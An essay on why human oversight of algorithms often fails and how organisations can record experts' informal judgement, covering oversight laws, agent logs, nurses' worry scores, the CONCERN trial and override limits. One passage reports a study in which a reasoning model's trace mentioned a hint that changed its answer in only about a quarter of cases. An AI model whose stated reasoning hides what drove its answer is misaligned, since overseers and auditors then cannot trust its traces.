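Laws that require human oversight of an algorithm assume that the overseer can correct it. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for such oversight. One example he gives is a Washington State law that lets agencies base important decisions on facial recognition if those decisions are "subject to meaningful human review". Drawing on research into how people use algorithms, Green argues that the assumption is mostly false because people cannot reliably do what such policies expect of them.

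He thinks this makes the policies harmful as well as ineffective. An agency that could not defend an inaccurate or unfair algorithm on its merits can adopt it anyway, because a person will make the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame that person.

Green's conclusion about reliability is hard to reject, given how few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. But unreliable oversight may still be worth having. Call workers in Allegheny County caught many of their tool's worst errors. They had the records and training they needed to disagree with it, though, and requiring a human to decide does not guarantee either.

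Green would require an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify the choice in writing and give evidence that people can oversee the algorithm as planned. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved that case. Responsibility would then rest mainly with those who chose the system. This seems fairer than leaving it with a clerk, but an agency can hardly give evidence of how its staff will oversee a new system without first testing it.

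The clerk is what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares operators of automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, though he had limited power to prevent the failure, and this protects the technology and the company behind it.

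One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators then reduced the emergency water supply, which made things much worse, and early accounts blamed human error. The operators did make that error, but the designers had given them a panel on which a valve stuck open could look closed.

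Petrov believed that investigators had tried to do the same to him, even though his decision was correct. The user of an AI agent could easily end up in the same position. If her agent sends a confidential file to the wrong client after she has clicked "approve" for the fortieth time that morning, the company can say that a human authorised it.

### What an agent's log shows

A good log should protect her by showing what the agent did and what she could have known. Current proposals for logging agents, including the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, cover an agent's inputs, the commands it sends to other software (tool calls), and the text it generates while working towards an answer (reasoning traces).

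With such a log, an auditor could reconstruct most of what happened when the baker's agent ordered too much cream. The log would contain her instruction, the supplier's prices, the agent's calculation of the amount, the order and the time of her approval. It would show that nobody had told the agent about the closure, but not why the baker approved the order.

More detail about the agent cannot answer that question, and it may make the baker look worse. The auditor will find pages of apparently careful reasoning from the agent and a single click from the baker, though she may have had a better reason than any in those pages.

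The agent's reasoning trace is not a full account of its reasons either. When Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet often changed its answer because of a hint in the question, but its reasoning mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of those cases. That model is old, and newer ones may do better. Still, an auditor should treat a trace as evidence about why an agent acted, much like a person's own explanation.

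A company could also record how long the user looked at the request and whether she opened the file. These records would help show whether she paid attention, which matters for deciding how much blame she deserves, but they would not show what she was thinking.

The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits can also change what an organisation does. In Britain, audits had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities, where outsiders could rarely judge the quality of the work directly. Auditors often checked the organisation's own procedures for controlling quality instead, so organisations had to make their work easy to audit. Power thought this could go wrong if staff produced paperwork for the auditors and carried on as before, or if they gradually came to shape their work around the paperwork.

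At the bank, an auditor who cannot judge the officer's impression of a borrower can still check that she filled in the box for reasons. If the bank then reports that 98% of overrides have a recorded reason, that figure only measures how often officers fill in the box. An officer who cannot put what she noticed into words may decide not to override, or may record a reason that was not the real one.

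Power interprets how institutions behave but does not measure how often audits do harm, and some records do protect people. For example, New York police officers filled in a form after stopping someone in the street, and they could justify the stop by ticking a vague box such as "furtive movements", which gave a reader very little information about it. But a statistician used millions of these forms to compare whom the police stopped with what they found, and a federal judge relied on this evidence in *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013) when ruling that the police had discriminated by race.

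### Judging the reasoning or the results

An organisation can hold people to account for how they decide, which psychologists call process accountability, or for how their decisions turn out, which they call outcome accountability. Process accountability suits judgements that people can explain, but outcome accountability requires no explanation, so it is attractive when the reasons for a judgement are unrecorded.

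The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experimental evidence in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They found that people who expect to justify a decision think more carefully only if they learn this before making up their minds and don't know what the audience wants to hear. People who know the audience's opinion tend to shift towards it, and people who have already committed themselves tend to look for arguments in their own defence.

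Many workplaces meet neither condition. A loan officer usually knows that her managers paid a lot for the system and want her to use it, and they may ask for her reasons only after a borrower defaults.

Lerner and Tetlock also concluded that accountability for process usually improves judgement more than accountability for outcomes. People who answer only for results may, for example, keep putting money into a failing project in the hope of rescuing it. But later experiments suggest that the advantage depends on the task. Bart de Langhe, Stijn van Osselaer and Berend Wierenga reported in 2011 that process accountability helped when people could consider each clue separately and add up the effects, but had no such advantage when the meaning of one clue depended on the others. People seem to handle the second kind of task by comparing the whole case with cases they remember, and having to explain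 themselves did not improve this. Much expert perception probably works similarly.

In a 2017 paper, Welton Chang, Tetlock and three other researchers tested both kinds of accountability over a longer period, using a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand people. Forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their method, and the gap grew over time. Those who answered for their method were better at passing on useful knowledge to others. An organisation that judges its experts only by results may therefore get better decisions but learn less about how the experts make them.

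The forecasters had an advantage that many professionals lack, because they made many predictions and soon found out whether they were right. Suppose 20% of the applicants a bank's system rejects would default, but an officer who overrules it picks applicants whose risk of default is 10%. After 20 such loans, she can expect about two defaults. An officer with no insight, who picks at random from the same rejected applicants, would do at least that well about one time in five. After 200 loans, she can expect about 20 defaults, and the chance of having so few by luck is below one in a thousand. If she makes ten of these loans a year, the bank will need 20 years to collect that evidence.

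Holding people accountable for outcomes can also discourage them from taking good advice. This may have happened when the Chinese lender in Zhejiang began to judge its officers by the quality of their loans.

Some decisions happen only once, so they cannot be judged by their average outcome. Petrov thought he had an even chance of being right, and the fact that he was right is weak evidence about his judgement. His superiors could have learned more by asking what he did before he decided. According to Chatham House, he compared the readings from other satellites, which agreed with the warning, and looked for visual confirmation, which bad weather prevented. He could have recorded these checks and their results in a complete logbook, even if he could not have recorded his gut feeling.

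## How can informal judgement be put on record, and at what cost?

Nurses often have gut feelings, as Petrov did, that are hard to record. A nurse may be sure that a patient is getting worse while his pulse, temperature and blood pressure still look normal, and a busy doctor will want to know why she is sure. Because a delay can kill the patient, hospital researchers have worked hard on ways to record such judgements, and much of the evidence comes from their work.

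### Interviews about real incidents

In the critical decision method, which the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed in the 1980s, an interviewer asks an expert about one real event. An expert who is asked more generally how she does her job may say only that it is intuition or experience. The expert chooses an incident in which her judgement made a difference and tells the story without interruption. She and the interviewer then arrange it on a timeline and mark each moment when she noticed something or could have acted differently. The interviewer asks about each moment in detail, for example what she saw and heard, what it reminded her of and what else she considered doing. Finally, the interviewer asks hypothetical questions about the incident, such as what a beginner would have missed.

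Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used the method in a 1993 study of 17 experienced nurses in newborn intensive care. These nurses often suspected an infection in a premature baby before laboratory tests confirmed it. Their first accounts were vague, but the detailed questions brought out 70 specific cues, and Crandall and Getchell-Reiter could not find 25 of them in the medical or training literature. Some cues were the opposite of those in adults. Klein later explained that an adult with an infection tends to become irritable, whereas a premature baby goes quiet. The nurses therefore worried when a baby who had always cried on the scales stayed silent.

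*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills* (1995) examined how nurses recognise a bowel infection that kills 20% to 40% of the babies who get it. Its early signs resemble those of an immature digestive system, and the teaching literature barely covered them. A sign that means little by itself may matter a great deal alongside another, so a checklist that treats each sign separately could miss combinations that a nurse would notice.

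Most of this knowledge was relational in Collins's sense, since the nurses could put it into words once somebody asked the right questions. But an interview cannot establish that a cue is reliable, because nurses tend to remember the babies they were right to worry about and forget the false alarms.

Suppose 20 babies in 1,000 have an infection, and 18 of those 20 go quiet. If 10% of the healthy babies also go quiet for harmless reasons, that adds 98 more, so only about one quiet baby in six is infected. The nurses' stories would sound as convincing as if every quiet baby had been ill. A hospital should therefore treat the cues from these interviews as possible signs of infection, and count how often each one appears in babies with and without infections.

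The interviews also take a lot of skilled work, which may be why they are rarely done. *The Critical Decision Method in Uncovering the Cognitive Work of Nursing*, a literature review, found only eight nursing studies that had used the method. Its main use is probably in training. *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method* (2026) describes how researchers used such interviews to write realistic scenarios for teaching student nurses to recognise sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

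### Describing an impression can damage it

There is some evidence that putting a perception into words makes it worse, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing. In 1990 the psychologists Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some then wrote a description of the robber's face, while others did an unrelated task. Those who had described the face were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick the robber out of a line-up.

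In 2014 dozens of laboratories published a joint attempt to repeat the experiment. When participants described the robber straight after the video and saw the line-up about 20 minutes later, describing him lowered the share of correct identifications by 4 percentage points. When they waited 20 minutes before describing him and then saw the line-up, it lowered the share by 16 points. The effect is real but smaller than it first seemed, and it depends heavily on timing.

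These experiments did not test professionals on their own work, and a nurse's work differs from picking a stranger out of a line-up. Training may also protect people from the effect. In a 1996 study of memory for wines, Joseph Melcher and Schooler found that describing a wine harmed the memory of regular wine drinkers who had no training, but not of trained experts. People who have learned a good vocabulary for what they perceive may lose less when they put it into words.

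Still, the timing result suggests an easy precaution: having people record their judgement before they describe what it rests on. Critical decision interviews already follow this order because they take place long after the decision. A form that makes a nurse explain her worry before she can report it reverses the order.

### Recording worry without asking for proof

A hospital can also ask nurses to report that they are worried without making them prove they are right. Dutch researchers designed a form for this, the Dutch-Early-Nurse-Worry-Indicator-Score. *Surgical ward nurses' responses to worry* (2018) lists its nine indicators: breathing, circulation, temperature, mental state, agitation, pain, an unexpected course of recovery, the patient saying he doesn't feel well, and the nurse's subjective impression. A nurse can therefore report that a patient's breathing seems wrong even if his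 breathing rate is normal.

The indicators came from earlier research on why nurses call for help. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, a review of that research, found that nurses often described being worried before the patient's vital signs changed. But all the evidence was retrospective, and a nurse who knows that a patient collapsed may remember being more worried than she was.

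Gooske Douw and her colleagues therefore had nurses on three surgical wards fill in the form once a shift, and again whenever they became worried. Of the 3,522 patients in the study, published in 2016, 102 died unexpectedly or had an unplanned transfer to intensive or high-dependency care. The researchers compared several ways of predicting which patients these would be, scoring each by its AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

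| What the prediction used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whether the nurse was worried | 0.81 |
| The worry indicators | 0.85 |
| Vital signs | 0.86 |
| Vital signs and whether the nurse was worried | 0.87 |
| Vital signs and the worry indicators | 0.91 |

The nurses' worry predicted slightly less well than the vital signs, but combining the two improved prediction. Most of the improvement came from the indicators, and very little from the bare fact that a nurse was worried. Asking nurses roughly what seems wrong therefore appears worthwhile, even without asking for proof.

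The nurses' worry may have predicted outcomes partly by causing them, a weakness that also affected the study of university advisers. Of the 102 outcomes, 97 were transfers, and a worried nurse can bring about a transfer by calling a doctor. The problem matters most for patients whose vital signs would not yet justify calling an emergency team, a group that *Capturing early signs of deterioration* (Douw, Huisman-de Waal and colleagues, 2017) examined separately.

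An even simpler record can work. In *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019), nurses at the Mayo Clinic rated their worry about each patient on a five-point scale, producing ratings for 31,159 patient-shifts. When the rating was above 2, the odds of a transfer to intensive care in the next 24 hours were about 18 times as high. If one patient in 200 would normally need such a transfer, a rating above 2 would raise the chance to about 8%. The rating is very informative, but more than nine in ten of these warnings would not be followed by a transfer.

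Counting only transfers misses some correct warnings, because a patient can get worse and then recover on the ward. Reviewers checked 492 cases in which the nurses' ratings indicated deterioration, and confirmed it in 77% of them. Nurses with more than a year's experience were right in 79% of their cases, compared with 68% for newer nurses, as one would expect if nurses learn to recognise deterioration with experience.

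The main weakness of this method is vagueness. *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) points out that hospitals often accept worry as a reason to call for help, although it is not always clear what it means to worry. One nurse may rate as 3 what another would rate as 1, and an auditor can't tell from the rating what the nurse saw. But because she recorded it before the outcome, the auditor can compare a few hundred of her ratings with what happened to the patients, which is a fairer test of her judgement than reasons she might have thought of afterwards.

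Recording a worry does not ensure that anyone responds to it. *Surgical nurses' responses to worry*, a Dutch focus-group study, notes that neither the scientific literature nor the guidelines cover how nurses should act on their worry when a patient's vital signs do not trigger an alarm.

### Complaints typed into an override box

Hospital software alerts doctors when, for example, a prescription might interact with another drug. A doctor who overrides an alert can often type a comment, but hospitals mostly leave these comments unread. At Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, a student reviewing overrides happened to notice that some comments described faults in the alerts. Those comments led to the discovery of five faulty alerts, according to Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors*.

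Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, then searched the group's comments systematically. For every alert rule with at least ten comments, they read a sample and judged whether the rule was broken. Of 120 rules, 62 were broken, 13 could be improved and 45 were fine. The broken ones made up 26% of all the rules then in use, far more than the researchers had expected.

They also looked for a quicker way to find the broken rules. Ranking the rules by their number of comments put only 8 broken rules in the top 20, when a random choice would have found about 10. Searching for words that express annoyance found 16, and a simple machine-learning classifier found 17. A hospital with little money could therefore get most of the benefit by searching for a list of such words.

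The comments worked because the staff knew something that the alert's designers did not, and anyone could check it by inspecting the alert. Other comments contain facts about a single patient. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert that recommended blood-pressure treatment for people with kidney disease. Doctors typed 98 comments, some of which explained that the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug. A hospital could add that fact to the patient's record so that the alert accounts for it next time. Like the advisers' notes at Georgia State, such comments can record reasons that nobody could infer from the decision alone.

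However, most people write nothing. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* counted the reasons for more than four million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. In 38% of cases the user gave no reason, and in 43% the user picked "physician approved override" from a menu, which records only that a doctor wanted the drug. Users typed a comment in fewer than one in 200 cases, and 68% of those comments were meaningless strings of letters such as "CCCC".

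### Reasons that are easy to defend

A hospital could respond by making everyone give a proper reason, but this may change the decision as well as the record. In a 1991 experiment, Wilson and Schooler asked students to taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Students who only rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts (average correlation 0.55). Students who first listed their reasons for liking or disliking each jam barely agreed with the experts (0.11).

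Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people think of reasons that are easy to put into words, which may not be why they liked or disliked something, and then change their opinion to fit. A student who can't describe a jam's flavour may write about its lumps instead, and then rate it lower for being lumpy.

A bail judge who has to justify detaining a defendant may cite his out-of-state address because it is easy to write down, and leave out a better reason that she noticed in the wording of the charge.

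The jam tasters were students without special knowledge of jam, so the experiment may exaggerate the effect on experts, who have more practice in explaining themselves. An organisation can also reduce the danger by asking for the decision before the reasons, and by offering "I can't say exactly" as an option so that nobody has to invent a reason. It would then learn how often its staff rely on judgements they can't explain, and could compare the results of those overrides with the results of overrides that came with a stated reason. An unexplained override is still unacceptable where the law demands a reason, as it does when the police search someone.

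### Asking for an adjustment

When the purpose is a better prediction, asking people for a number may be more useful than asking for a reason. Organisations usually ask for a complete forecast, which the algorithm then uses as one of its inputs. Rouba Ibrahim, Song-Hee Kim and Jordan Tong showed in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (2021) that the choice of number matters, and they propose asking only how much the algorithm should change its forecast to allow for information it does not have.

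The example of the baker and the street fair shows why this helps. The system forecasts 100 loaves, which is right for an ordinary day, and the fair will add 60. Suppose the baker's estimates are right on average, but she typically misjudges ordinary sales by 20 loaves in either direction and the fair's effect by only 5.

If she gives the system her complete forecast, it can subtract its own forecast of 100 to work out how many loaves she thinks the fair will add. But the result contains her errors about both ordinary sales and the fair, which together are typically √(20² + 5²), or about 21 loaves. If she instead reports only how many loaves to add for things the system doesn't account for, her answer is typically off by only 5, because she doesn't have to estimate ordinary sales, which the system does better.

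The advantage comes entirely from random error. If the baker always guessed exactly 20 loaves too high, the system could learn this from past forecasts and subtract it. Ibrahim and her co-authors prove that the two questions work equally well for perfectly consistent forecasters. Asking for the adjustment helps more as people become more erratic in handling information the system already has, and less as they become more erratic in handling information only they have. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

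This goes further than the advice Balakrishnan and colleagues gave their participants, who still made the final prediction and could slip back into averaging. Here the system does the addition, and the log has a separate figure for what the person claimed to know. After ten fairs, anyone can compare the baker's adjustments with the extra bread people bought.

The method depends on her knowing which facts the system already uses. If the fair is in the system's calendar and the forecast of 160 already includes it, her extra 60 will produce far too much bread. Showing her a list of the system's inputs beside the question would help. The method also works better for facts with precedents, such as earlier fairs, than for unusual ones. A loan officer who wants a loan to go through may exaggerate her adjustment, unless the bank finds a way to reward honest reports.

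### Reading worry from behaviour

All these methods require someone to stop to record something. On a paper chart, a worried nurse could circle a value in red or put a coloured sheet at the front. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* observes that electronic records offer nothing as noticeable, and that other staff rarely view the comments nurses enter. But a worried nurse also behaves differently, and the record shows this even if she writes no comment.

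CONCERN, an early warning system that researchers at Columbia University developed with several hospitals, uses these traces. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2025) gives two examples. A nurse may measure a patient's vital signs every two hours when the ward's rules require it only every six. Or she may hold back a scheduled dose of a drug that slows the heart because the patient's pulse is about 60 instead of the usual 90 or so. CONCERN also uses checks made at unusual times.

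The developers trained the system on 217,166 hospital stays to predict, from the previous 24 hours of records, whether a patient would deteriorate in the next 24. Every hour it rates each patient green, yellow or red. The rating appears on the list of patients that nurses and doctors see when they log in, and they can click it to see which patterns produced it. The system does not interrupt them or require a response.

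The researchers tested CONCERN in 74 units of four hospitals in the north-eastern United States between October 2020 and October 2022. The trial ran for a year at each of two hospital groups. The researchers randomly chose 37 units to see the ratings, and the other 37 carried on as usual. The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays by adults and left out patients who were receiving only comfort care or had asked not to be resuscitated. The results, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, were as follows.

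| Outcome | With CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 181 | 265 | 35.6% lower risk |
| Average length of stay | 6.6 days | 7.2 days | 11.2% shorter, as published |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 7.5% lower risk |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 24.9% higher risk |
| Cardiac or respiratory arrest | 123 | 128 | Not significant |
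| Readmission within 30 days | 2,544 | 2,234 | Not significant |

The 35.6% (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%) refers to the instantaneous risk of death, meaning the risk at any given moment for a patient still in hospital. In absolute terms, 0.55% of patients died with CONCERN and 0.95% without it, so NEJM Journal Watch calculates that hospitals would have to use it for 250 patients to prevent one death.

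The 11.2% reduction in length of stay looks slightly too high. An earlier version of the paper, *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024), reports a ratio of 0.914 between the two groups, which means stays were 8.6% shorter. The unadjusted averages, 157.9 and 172.7 hours, also differ by 8.6%.

The extra transfers to intensive care may be part of how the system saved lives, since doctors who notice a problem earlier can move the patient sooner. But the analysis counted only the first bad event of each stay, so it recorded a patient who moved to intensive care and later died there as a transfer, not a death. A system that only hastened transfers could therefore appear to prevent deaths.

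A rough calculation suggests that this cannot explain the whole result. At the usual-care rate, the CONCERN group would have had about 314 deaths, 133 more than it did. It also had about 58 more transfers than it would have had at the usual-care rate. Even if all 58 of those patients had died in intensive care and would otherwise have died on the ward, more than half of the difference in deaths would remain. These figures are not adjusted for age, illness and time in intensive care, but adjusting for them barely changed the estimate for deaths.

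It is harder to say how much of the benefit came from the nurses' judgement, because the trial compared a whole package, including training and a new display, with usual care. Other warning systems have had mixed results. In *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration* (2013), 10.4% of the patients with an automated alert died, compared with 1.2% of the others, so the alerts did identify patients at higher risk. Yet notifying a nurse made no difference to how many of the flagged patients died or went to intensive care, possibly because the nurses already knew who was at risk. CONCERN instead passes information from the nurses to the doctors.

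*Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure what the charting patterns contribute. The study used records from intensive care units at 208 American hospitals to predict cardiac arrest or death 12 hours ahead. When a standard score based on vital signs flagged a patient, it was right 12% of the time. A model based on how often nurses recorded observations was right 19% of the time, and a model that used both kinds of data was right 26% of the time. The combined model also caught slightly more of the patients who deteriorated.

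This comparison gives the combined model an advantage, because the researchers fitted it to the data, whereas the standard score used fixed points and a fixed threshold. Some of the improvement may therefore come from weighting the same vital signs better. In intensive care, nurses may also check a patient often because a doctor ordered it, and a system could read that order directly. The study supports the idea that charting patterns are informative, but it does not separate what the nurses knew from what was already evident in the vital signs.

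### What a red icon leaves out

CONCERN shows that there is worry about a patient, but not what caused it. A doctor who sees a red icon can find out that nurses have been measuring the patient's blood pressure unusually often, but not that one of them thought he looked pale. The worry may not have begun with a nurse. In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher, points out that a relative may have rushed out to fetch someone, or a medical student may have come in asking for more information.

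This is often enough to treat the patient, because the doctor can go to the bedside and look while the patient is still pale. An auditor who reads the record a month later can confirm that the nurse made extra checks, but cannot reconstruct what she saw.

The trial also did not establish what happens when hospitals adopt the system without room for the extra transfers. Peter Liu, who summarised the trial for the medical site JournalFeed, recommends that hospitals increase their intensive-care capacity before adopting it.

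### When staff know what the system reads

Once nurses know that CONCERN responds to extra checks, they may make extra checks to turn the icon red. Gleason thinks this could be good, because it would give nurses an effective way to show their worry. But if many nurses did it whenever they wanted a doctor to come quickly, doctors would soon learn very little from a red icon. A nurse who sees a red icon may also check the patient more often, which then helps to keep the icon red.

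The researchers foresaw that charting might change, and had planned to update the model every three months. They checked its performance at one hospital group before starting at the other, found no need for an update, and used the same version throughout. This is reassuring for the length of the trial, but it is weaker evidence of how nurses will chart after five years, or if managers start using the ratings to decide how many staff a ward gets.

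The signal can also weaken without anyone trying to influence it. Gleason notes that charting habits differ between nurses on the same ward, and that a nurse on a hectic shift may enter measurements late. The sickest patients could then look stable just when their nurse is busiest. A hospital that installed sensors to record every patient's pulse once a minute would have better pulse data, but the number of readings would no longer depend on how worried the nurses were.

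Reading people's behaviour also raises a question of consent. The ethics boards at both hospital groups approved the trial with a waiver of consent, which is common when researchers compare ways of running a whole ward. But nurses had agreed to keep records for the care of their patients, and CONCERN uses those records to infer what the nurses think. The hospitals did this openly, and the researchers held meetings with nurses and trained them to use the ratings. However, the developers will not share the algorithm, which they treat as intellectual property, so a nurse can see which patterns affected a rating but not the whole calculation.

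Asking each nurse for permission would be awkward, because the patients of a nurse who refused would get less reliable ratings. An agreement with the staff as a group seems more practical. It could specify who sees the data and how long the hospital keeps them, and rule out using them to assess individual nurses. That restriction matters because Rossetti and colleagues describe CONCERN as a new way of measuring the value of nursing. Such a measure could help nurses argue for more staff, but a manager could also use it to rank nurses by how often they seemed worried.

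Staff also have reason to fear for their jobs, since the sales team in Pachidi's study lost theirs after helping to train a tool. CONCERN is less of a threat than most such systems because it needs a constant supply of new observations. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti says CONCERN would not work without nurses' decisions and expert opinions. But an employer can keep using a list of cues from critical decision interviews after the experts who supplied them have left. An expert who suspects this may withhold her best cues, and no interviewing technique will reveal what she left out.

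### Language models as interviewers and readers

Language models could make some of these methods much cheaper, because they can read millions of comments and ask thousands of people follow-up questions. In 2025 Supreeth Shashikumar and colleagues at the University of California San Diego tested a model that reads clinicians' notes. Their hospital already had an algorithm that predicts sepsis from measurements. When that algorithm's prediction was uncertain, the language model searched the notes for signs of another condition that resembles sepsis. In a test on 2,500 hospital visits, the combined system caught 72% of sepsis cases, and 53% of its alarms were correct. It made better predictions than the original algorithm alone, and a trial on live data gave similar results.

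This use has been tested better than most, but the study measured predictions and did not show that fewer patients died. The system also misses whatever the doctor never wrote down, as would any system that reads notes.

Language models have done well at interviewing people who want to talk. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel reported in 2025 on a field experiment with about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs. A human recruiter or an AI voice agent interviewed each applicant, and human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer and 17% more likely to be in the job after 30 days. The AI apparently brought out information that helped recruiters choose. But a job applicant tries to give the interviewer as much relevant information as possible, whereas an experienced nurse may not know what she has left unsaid.

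Evidence on that harder task is thin. Gianlucca Zuin and colleagues (2025) built an AI agent that questions employees to reconstruct undocumented knowledge about a company's data. It recovered nearly all of the knowledge in most tests, but the employees were simulated. Simulated employees can put everything they know into words, so the tests covered finding the right person to ask, but not drawing out a skill that its owner can't describe. More ambitious ideas have no results yet. *Tacit Signal Infrastructure* (Yuan, 2026) proposes AI systems that would follow an expert for years and model how she senses trouble, but presents this as a vision, not a working system.

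An AI interviewer may also make the problem in the jam experiment worse. A human interviewer who doesn't understand an expert's hunch has to keep asking, but a language model can immediately suggest a plausible reason and ask her to confirm it. If she agrees because the suggestion sounds sensible, the record will contain a clear and checkable reason that had nothing to do with her decision.

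## How should the right to override be granted when reasons cannot be checked?

A loan officer who can't explain why she distrusts a borrower can still predict that he will default. The bank can wait to see whether he does, and so judge her by her results even if it can't check her reasons. How much freedom it should give her in the meantime depends on whether it sees the results, how many there are, and whether anyone else knows what she knows.

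### A limited number of overrides

The simplest design limits how often people may override. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, tested a limit at a Chinese retailer with more than 59,000 smart vending machines and about 4,000 products. An AI system decides how much of each product to stock, but workers may know things it doesn't, such as that a nearby school has closed for the holidays. The researchers randomly assigned 553 workers to have no overrides, to override freely, or only to reduce the system's chosen amounts, at most twice per machine. The table compares the two groups that could override with the group that could not.

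| Right to override | Inventory | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 1.95% lower | 1.19% lower |
| At most two reductions per machine | 1.28% lower | No harm |

Less inventory saves money as long as customers still find what they want. Workers with free overrides reduced stock the most, but some of what they removed would have sold. If limiting overrides had only led workers to make fewer cuts of the same quality, the reductions in stock and sales should both have shrunk by about a third, leaving sales almost 0.8% lower. Sales did not fall, so workers with a limit seem to have chosen better products to cut. Zhao and colleagues confirmed this by estimating the effect of the overrides themselves rather than the effect of being free to make them.

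The gains were largest for experienced workers, for products on which workers had strong incentives, and for products whose sales were still growing. The retail merchants in Kesavan and Kushwaha's experiment also did best with growing products. In a simulation, a policy tailored to these differences raised the probability of a sale by a further 9.1%.

Limiting the number of overrides can improve people's choices. Suppose a worker doubts the system's figures for five products in one machine. She knows that two of them sell mainly to schoolchildren, who are on holiday, and cutting those saves 10 each. She has only a vague feeling about the other three, and cutting those loses 4 each on average. If she can override as often as she likes, she cuts all five and gains 8. If she is allowed only two overrides, she cuts the two products she is surest about and gains 20.

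If she could not tell her good doubts from her bad ones, she would gain only 3.2 on average by making two cuts at random, less than by making all five. So a limit works only if people have some idea which of their doubts are well founded. The vending-machine workers apparently did, but a limit would not help someone who feels equally sure of every doubt.

The worker can also compare all the products in a machine before she chooses, but a loan officer with a monthly limit meets applicants one at a time, so she has to decide whether to save an override for someone who hasn't applied yet. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models this problem for caseworkers who allocate scarce housing to homeless families. The best policy is to override only if the gain is at least as large as the expected value of keeping the override for later.

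Suppose the officer has one override left and one more applicant to come after the present one. Overriding gains nothing for half of all applicants, 10 for another 40%, and 100 for the remaining 10%, so the average gain is 14. She should pass up a gain of 10 today, because saving the override for the next applicant gains 14 on average. Now suppose the useful overrides gain 25 or 40 instead of 10 or 100. The average is still 14, but she should take a gain of 25 immediately, even with three more applicants to come. Saving the override therefore makes sense when a few cases matter far more than the rest. The overall size of the gains makes no difference, because doubling every gain would also double the value of waiting.

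In records from St. Louis, Pokharel and colleagues found that caseworkers departed from the usual rule most often on Mondays and early in the financial year. Work schedules could produce this pattern. Using overrides early would be sensible if the gains from each were fairly similar, but if they vary widely, a family in serious danger may arrive after the overrides have run out.

Overrides in this model never do harm, so a limit can only reduce the total benefit. The reason to limit overrides is to prevent bad ones, but a limit will also prevent some good ones. A nurse who has used both of her overrides should not have to keep quiet about a third patient who is getting worse. A hospital could let her exceed the limit if a colleague agrees, or exempt overrides that only call for help.

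An organisation can instead limit the size of each change. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even if only slightly. The participants' forecasts improved because they relied on the algorithm more, so the result is not evidence that their changes contained private information. A tight limit would also have stopped the baker from adding 60 loaves for the street fair.

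### Authority earned by track record

A bank could start everyone with a few overrides and give more to people whose overrides turn out well. To do this, it would have to distinguish skill from luck.

Suppose an override succeeds if it turns out better than following the system, and an officer with no special knowledge succeeds half the time. The bank wants to recognise officers who succeed 60% of the time. It accepts a 5% chance of promoting an officer who is only guessing, and wants an 80% chance of promoting one who is as good as that. The number of overrides it needs from each officer is approximately

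(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.6 − 0.5)²,

or about 150. The figures 1.645 and 0.84 are the numbers of standard deviations that correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

An officer who guesses will be right 75 times in 150 on average, and will reach 86 correct less than 5% of the time. An officer with a 60% success rate will be right 90 times on average, and will reach 86 a little less than 80% of the time. The same calculation gives the following results for other success rates.

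| True success rate | Overrides needed | Time at 10 a year | Time at 200 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | About 620 | 62 years | 3 years |
| 60% | About 150 | 15 years | 9 months |
| 70% | About 37 | Nearly 4 years | 10 weeks |

The bank will still make mistakes. Suppose 10 of its 100 officers succeed 60% of the time, much like the minority of bail judges who beat the algorithm, and the other 90 are guessing. The bank can expect to promote eight of the 10 good officers and four or five of the 90 who are guessing, so more than a third of the people it promotes will have no special knowledge.

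Requiring overrides to be right at least 50% of the time makes sense only if a good override gains about as much as a bad one loses. A nurse who calls a doctor to a patient may be worth heeding if she is right one time in six, because a false alarm takes only a few minutes. A loan officer who lends against the system's advice may need to be right more than 80% of the time, because one default can wipe out the profit on several good loans.

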